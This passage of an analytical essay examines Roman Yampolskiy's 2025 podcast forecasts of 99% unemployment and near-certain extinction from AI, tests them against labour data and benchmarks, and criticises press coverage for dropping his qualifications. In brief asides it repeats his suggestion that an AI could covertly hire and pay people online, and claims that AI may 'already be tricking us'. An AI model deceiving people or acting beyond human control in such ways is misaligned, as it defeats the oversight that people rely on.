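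Comparative advantage is another reason for people to keep working, even if AI is better at everything. In *A Yale economist says AGI won't automate most jobs*, Lichtenberg (2026) summarizes why AI would leave those jobs to people: "they're not worth the trouble". Suppose an AI system could earn $1,000 an hour designing drugs, or save a firm $40 an hour by doing its accounts. As long as there is more drug design than the available systems can do, the firm can't outbid the drug company for them, so it keeps its accountant. Yampolskiy would point to the $20 AI subscription. If computing power becomes cheap enough for AI to do both jobs, the accountant has to compete with that price. Comparative advantage may then leave people with useful work, but at a wage too low to live on.

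Yampolskiy and the economists partly agree that adoption will be slow. Alex Tabarrok of George Mason University told Lichtenberg (2026), in *You're looking at the AI revolution all wrong, top economist says*, that the transition would be slower than "the doomsters" think, and that most economists share this view. Yampolskiy makes the same point with his example of the video phone, though it may exaggerate the delay. A video phone is useless until other people have one, whereas a single firm can use an AI worker straight away, and its competitors may then have to follow. Tyler Cowen, also of George Mason, goes further and says that AI "will not bring mass unemployment" but will change most jobs (Fortune, 2026).

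Tabarrok's most original objection is that less work need not mean fewer workers. His Marginal Revolution post *AI, Unemployment and Work* (2026) compares a hypothetical 40% unemployment rate with a three-day week. The total hours are about the same, but society shares them out differently. He notes that annual working hours in the United States have fallen by about 40% since 1870, from nearly 3,000 to about 1,800, without a rise in unemployment.

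The average American private-sector working week is 34.4 hours. If Yampolskiy's 99% of work disappeared and everyone shared the rest, each person would work about 21 minutes a week. Nobody could live on wages from that, so people would need income from somewhere else, such as a state payment or a share in the machines. Yampolskiy told Bartlett that this part "seems easy", because free labour creates enough wealth to provide for everyone, and that the hard problem is what people would do with their time. But creating enough wealth for everyone doesn't determine who owns it. Lichtenberg found that employers were already keeping the hours AI saves. One technology chief said that a task that once took eight hours now took two, so he could get 20 hours' worth of work.

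### Capability by December 2026

The best test of Yampolskiy's claim about computer work is the Remote Labor Index, which uses real freelance projects that clients paid for. It measures how often an AI agent's work is at least as good as a human professional's. Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* in October 2025, a month after Bartlett's interview. The best agent they tested succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

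The 2.5% makes it hard to believe that the models of September 2025 could replace 60% of jobs. Yampolskiy did say that about half of all jobs are considered pointless and could disappear, which may explain part of his figure, but employers could abolish those jobs without AI.

The rise to 41.3% supports him much better. The best score rose more than sixteenfold in 13 months, and if progress continues at anything like that speed, his date of 2027 for most computer work won't seem unreasonable. But the best model still failed on most projects. A freelance project also has a clear brief and an end, while an employee handles many different tasks and has to notice when something has gone wrong. Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, found no occupation in the US government's job database for which Claude handles every task.

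The index covers only work that people can do remotely, so it can't test the forecast about plumbers. Yampolskiy offered little evidence for that forecast. When Bartlett said that Tesla and other companies were developing humanoid robots "at light speed", Yampolskiy replied that robot bodies were not "a huge game changer", since an AI can already hire people over the internet and pay them in Bitcoin. Robot bodies may indeed make little difference to the danger from AI, but his reply counts against the employment forecast, because the people an AI hires would have jobs.

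Driving, which he and Bartlett discussed at length, shows that progress in automating physical work can be uneven. Waymo was giving more than half a million driverless rides a week in November 2026, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...*. The same month, California barred its cars from freeways after several drove into a construction closure.

### Deployment by December 2026

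Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026) show that a quarter of American businesses use AI, as do more than 60% of computing and publishing firms. Using AI can mean anything from one employee with a chatbot to a whole automated department, so these figures are weak evidence of how much work AI has taken over.

The clearest sign of harm is among the young. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, August 2026) found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. This fits Yampolskiy's expectation that fewer people will qualify for work as machines take over the simpler tasks. But the gap is within one age group in certain occupations, and as the title indicates, the paper found no widespread displacement.

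McCrory also reported weaker hiring of young people in exposed jobs, but found that unemployment had not risen faster among workers whose tasks Claude often automates than among other workers. Both findings can be true, because unemployment figures by occupation may leave out a graduate who never got a first job and so has no previous occupation to record. McCrory works for a company that sells AI and might prefer good news about jobs, but his conclusion contradicts his own chief executive and is consistent with the national figures. The unemployment rate stayed between 4.1% and 4.3% from March to October 2026, before falling to 4.0% in November.

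Rainey reports that the labour force shrank by a million over the year to November. People who gave up looking for work aren't counted in the unemployment rate. Some of that million may have left because of AI, but even if all of them did, they would be less than 1% of the labour force.

For unemployment to reach 99% by the end of 2030, the number of Americans in work would have to fall by about 3.4 million a month for four years. Klein estimates that employers normally hire roughly 5 million people a month, while about as many leave or lose their jobs. Employers would therefore first have to cut hiring by about two thirds, and then keep cutting. McCrory doesn't expect AI to raise unemployment noticeably by the summer of 2027, but he accepts that standard economic models allow for a much more abrupt change if AI begins to automate innovation itself.

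## How did the programmes and the press present his claims, and what criticism followed?

Yampolskiy followed his 99% figure with a warning that employers might not use the technology for a long time. The Diary of a CEO cut that warning from its opening trailer, and four of the six news reports compared below omit it. None of the six includes an outside expert's view on whether the forecast was plausible. Few experts seem to have responded directly to either interview, and the sharpest criticism of such forecasts targeted other people.

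### Title, description and trailer

Four days after its release, the video's title was "These Are The Only 5 Jobs That Will Remain In 2030!", according to the blog post *AI expert Roman Yampolsky warns of 99% job losses by 2030* (2025). Yampolskiy doesn't list five jobs in the interview. He describes only one category, work that customers want a person to do, and doesn't say which jobs will be left in 2030.

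Other writers have since supplied the missing list, but their versions differ. Virk (2026), in *Will AI Take All Of Our Jobs*, attributes to him a list of five kinds of work: emotional, creative, handcrafted, oversight and regulation, and human companionship, which includes teaching. IBTimes UK's *He Coined the Term 'AI Safety'* lists only four: crafts, counselling, oversight of AI, and explaining AI to businesses and the public. Oversight is an odd choice for Yampolskiy, who argues that nobody can control a superintelligence. IBTimes UK addresses this by adding that supervision "buys time" even if control is temporary.

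The Diary Of A CEO wrote in its episode description that AI "will take 99% of jobs". The trailer goes further by reordering Yampolskiy's answer. It opens with his closing remark, that the capability to replace people will come very quickly, then moves to the 99% figure and omits what he said between the two.

A trailer can't include a whole answer, and the programme didn't invent the number. But the trailer left out his key qualification, "It doesn't mean it will be automated in practice", which is only nine words long. Without it, a claim about what machines could do becomes a forecast of what will happen to people's jobs.

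Bartlett returns to the subject at 83:49, in a chapter called "Are We Moving Toward Mass Unemployment?", which lasts about a minute. There Yampolskiy agrees with a milder claim, that unemployment might rise gradually over 20 years. None of the six reports mentions this.

Rogan's programme did almost nothing to promote any particular claim. The New Zealand listing is titled with the episode number and Yampolskiy's name, followed by a short biography and a clothing advertisement.

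### What the news reports kept

LADbible, a British site known for viral stories, reported the qualification that technology can exist without anyone adopting it, which most of the others left out. Nair (2025), in *AI expert reveals the only jobs that will still exist in 2030*, repeats the claim that AI will take 99% of jobs in five years. He adds the qualification in his last paragraph, "before we all reach panic stations", and gives Yampolskiy's example of the video phone. The headline refers to a "terrifying warning to humanity" and omits the qualification.

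Fortune's reporter, Burleigh (2025), in *AI expert says it's 'not a question' that AI will take over*, quotes Yampolskiy's answer as far as "But anything else can be fully automated" but leaves out his next sentence, the one about practice.

The headline has the same problem. Yampolskiy was talking about whether machines could do a job when he said, as Burleigh quotes him, "That is not even a question if it's possible", but the headline makes it "not a question" that AI will take over all jobs. He did add, "It's like, how soon before you [are] fired?", which partly justifies the headline. Fortune had less justification for presenting 60 to 80 free hours a week as "the plus side", since Yampolskiy had raised them as a problem.

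Entrepreneur reported that AI would "very quickly" gain the capacity to take over jobs such as teaching and accounting. Yampolskiy said those two words at the end of his answer, just after saying that people may have a lot more time with their jobs. The article left out that qualification, which the reporter had heard unless she took the quote from the trailer.

NDTV's *AI To Eliminate 99% Of Jobs By 2030, Warns Top Expert* (2025) and Windows Central's *AI expert Roman Yampolskiy warns of 99% job loss by 2030* also omit it. Windows Central credits Business Insider for its account of the interview, so it may have relied on quotations chosen by another reporter.

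| Report | Published | When the jobs go | Includes the qualification? | Other people cited on AI and work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nair, LADbible | 4 September 2025 | Within five years | Yes, in the last paragraph | None |
| Entrepreneur | 4 September 2025 | By 2030 | No | Hinton, Amodei |
| NDTV | 6 September 2025 | By 2030 | No | Amodei, Mo Gawdat |
| Windows Central | By 8 September 2025 | By 2030 | No | Bill Gates |
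| Burleigh, Fortune | 9 September 2025 | Within five years | No | Amodei, Vinod Khosla, Gates, Jensen Huang, Elon Musk |
| IBTimes UK | 2026 | Within five years | Yes | Amodei, Hinton |

Everyone in the last column is a technology executive, an investor or an AI scientist. The reporters used existing remarks by these people and didn't ask any of them about Yampolskiy's forecast. No labour economist appears in any of the six.

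The comparisons also make his forecast look less unusual than it was. Entrepreneur wrote that his predictions "match" those of other AI experts, then gave Amodei's figure of up to 20% unemployment. As Virk notes, American unemployment reached about 25% in 1933, so Amodei was describing something close to the Great Depression. Yampolskiy's figure is about four times the Depression's. Burleigh did point out the gap between the two men's forecasts. But she also said Yampolskiy "echoes" Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, because Huang expects a four-day week, which would still leave people with jobs.

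IBTimes UK gave the clearest explanation of what Yampolskiy meant: "His warning is about capability, not a fixed deadline." But the headline read "Your Job Has Five Years Left". The article also said he had given the qualification to KRON4, a Californian television station, although the words are from Bartlett's interview. It reported him as saying that the capability "may" come very quickly, when he said "will", which makes him sound less sure about the technology than he was.

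NDTV and IBTimes UK both attribute remarks to him that aren't in the interview transcript. NDTV reports him saying that employment provides income, structure, status and community, and that societies would have to replace all four. IBTimes UK quotes what it calls his admission that people may be "losing control of the pace of change itself". Machine transcripts garble words but rarely omit whole passages, so the remarks probably came from another interview or from a writer's paraphrase.

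### How the dates and numbers moved

Yampolskiy's "in five years" referred to robots and physical labour. The quotation in Windows Central begins "In five years, we're looking at levels of unemployment we've never seen before", which attaches the date to unemployment. He didn't say that sentence in his full answer, though he went straight from one subject to the other, so many listeners would have made the same connection. The blog post's version, evidently reworded in translation, reads "Five years from now, we'll be facing unemployment levels we've never seen before." The post also calls the programme "CEO Diaries".

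Entrepreneur reported that AGI would arrive by 2027 and that the labour market would collapse "three years later". NDTV gave the same gap two days afterwards. Yampolskiy never mentioned a three-year gap, and it looks like the difference between his dates of 2027 and 2030.

Other versions brought the job losses forward. Northeast Herald, an Indian site, said in its headline that 99% of jobs would disappear by 2027, his date for AGI. The article itself quotes him saying that physical labour could go in five years. Virk also shortened the period, to 24 months from September 2025. IBTimes UK inadvertently pushed the deadline back to 2031 by repeating "within the next five years" in 2026.

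The reported probability of doom also became more extreme. Windows Central wrote that Yampolskiy had "recently" put the chance of AI ending humanity at 99.999999%. He gave no such figure in either 2025 interview, and the article doesn't explain where it came from, though Fridman had already credited him with "many more nines" in 2024. Rogan's 99.9% implies a one in a thousand chance that humanity survives, whereas Windows Central's figure implies one in 100 million. Most readers probably take both numbers to mean that everyone will die, and Yampolskiy's argument gives no basis for choosing between them.

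Windows Central was also inconsistent about what he thinks people can do. It quoted him saying that safe AI is "not something we can actually do", and a few paragraphs later reported his belief that "we can still regain control over the technology". He wants people to stop before they build superintelligence.

### Gizmodo on the Rogan interview

Gizmodo's *Joe Rogan's Latest Episode Will Make You Question Everything About AI* handles the main number well. It attributes the 99.9% to Rogan, adds that Yampolskiy "didn't disagree", and quotes his reply about control, so readers can see that he was agreeing to someone else's figure.

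Gizmodo was less careful about the industry's own estimates. It quotes Yampolskiy giving a "20 to 30 percent" chance that humanity dies, while the machine transcript has 30%. Both versions could easily come from someone saying "twenty, thirty per cent" aloud, so the recording needs to be checked. The lower end matters a little because it is closer to the survey averages that he was overstating. Gizmodo also wrote that leading figures "quietly believe" in this risk, but in the quotation that follows, Yampolskiy says they are all "on the record".

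Gizmodo's article describes him as "no casual alarmist" and supports this with his doctorate and his years of research. These are good reasons to listen to him, but they don't make 99.9% a sound estimate. The article quotes nobody who thinks the figure is wrong. It closes by saying that the idea of AI "already tricking us" should give readers pause. Yampolskiy was more tentative, telling Rogan that "some people think it's already happening" and that nobody would know.

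Holistic News' *Superintelligence Will Destroy Humanity* was even more admiring of the Bartlett interview. It calls Yampolskiy "calm, analytical, and devoid of sensationalism", though a calm manner can make an extreme number more persuasive. It also cites his millions of views as confirmation that his message is alarming, but a large audience shows only that many people wanted to hear about it.

### Who criticised the interviews?

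The most direct reply comes from Rizwan Virk, a technology entrepreneur who wrote a book arguing that the world may be a simulation. He calls Yampolskiy a friend and an "AI doomer". In October 2026, more than a year after Bartlett's interview, he used the "only 5 jobs" claim as an example of what he calls an AI myth, a partly true story that people take too far. He accepts that AI will eliminate some jobs and is already better than people at certain office work, but he objects that predictions of mass unemployment ignore how technology raises productivity and moves people into different work.

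Yampolskiy had already answered that objection when he told Bartlett that AI is a worker and not a tool. Virk also argues that AI has improved so much at creative work, emotional support and companionship that few of the five categories would be safe. This would make the forecast bleaker, but it misses why Yampolskiy thought any work would survive. He expected some customers to want a human even when a machine was better, so better AI therapists wouldn't eliminate demand for human ones. Virk's criticism is partly of the programme's title, since the list of five and the 24-month deadline aren't in the interview.

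Yann LeCun was much harsher, but he was criticising Amodei. According to Capacity, a technology news site, he called Amodei's prediction of 20% job losses "ridiculously stupid" and said that current AI was nowhere near able to replace most white-collar workers. He would presumably think worse of Yampolskiy's 99%. LeCun also advised asking economists about employment, which applies equally to the reporters who covered Yampolskiy. Capacity adds that Huang shares LeCun's scepticism, so it is strange that Fortune presented Huang as an ally of Yampolskiy.

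The economist Robert Shiller, who won the Nobel prize in 2013, worries about how such predictions affect the people who hear them. Cirrone (2026), in *Nobel economist warns AI doomsday job fears could become self-fulfilling prophecy*, reports his view that the fears are warranted but that people should temper them. Shiller wasn't discussing Yampolskiy, but Yampolskiy's statement "You cannot retrain" could do harm if it persuaded a 20-year-old to give up a nursing course, particularly as he had also said that the jobs might last much longer.

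Rogan's audience is an obvious attraction for people who want governments to act on AI safety. A week before the Yampolskiy episode came out, *Joe Rogan on AI Safety* (Michael_2358, 2025), a post on a forum for people interested in effective altruism, drew attention to an earlier programme in which Rogan spent about twelve minutes on the subject. Rogan was appalled by a proposal in Congress to outlaw AI regulation for ten years. Michael_2358 described him as "very politically influential" and was surprised that he hadn't connected the proposal with Trump's supporters in venture capital, such as Marc Andreessen, a recent guest on Rogan's show. Rogan was already sympathetic to concerns about AI when he spent two hours discussing its dangers with Yampolskiy.

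Unemployment is easy to measure, and if it is far below 99% in 2030, listeners may decide that Yampolskiy was wrong about extinction as well. The two claims are separate, since superintelligence could be uncontrollable even if most people still had jobs when it arrived. Headlines that give a date without the qualification make this loss of trust more likely, as does Yampolskiy's choice of an unemployment rate to describe what machines could do.

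Yampolskiy complained to Rogan that critics don't engage with his work. The news coverage gave them little opportunity, because no reporter asked a critic about his claims. The hosts could also have questioned him further. Bartlett, for example, could have asked right after the 99% answer how many people Yampolskiy actually expected to be out of work in 2030.

### The claims in 2026

On 22 May 2026, The Diary of a CEO released a shorter cut of the discussion about jobs, with the question "Will It Really Take All Jobs?" in its new title. It describes the subject as "the jobs AI might replace". Both are closer to what Yampolskiy said than the original presentation was. But the description doesn't include any update to the forecast, so a new listener could easily think his five years start in 2026 rather than 2025.

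A month later he gave a long interview to VladTV, an American site that mostly covers hip-hop. In the headline of *AI Safety Expert Roman Yampolskiy*, VladTV wrote that AI "Has a 99.9% Chance of Wiping Out Humanity". The headline presents Rogan's number as the probability of extinction from AI in general and doesn't mention that it depends on somebody building a superintelligence.

VladTV's summary of the conversation is much gentler. In it, Yampolskiy acknowledges that "new opportunities may emerge" in the job market and warns of a disruptive transition if governments fail to prepare, whereas he had told Bartlett that AI would take the new jobs too. He also supports a moratorium on some superintelligence research until adequate safety measures exist, although he has argued for years that they never will. If the summary is accurate, he has softened his position on both subjects. But a promotional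 summary is weak evidence of a change, and the site may have put his views into more conventional terms.
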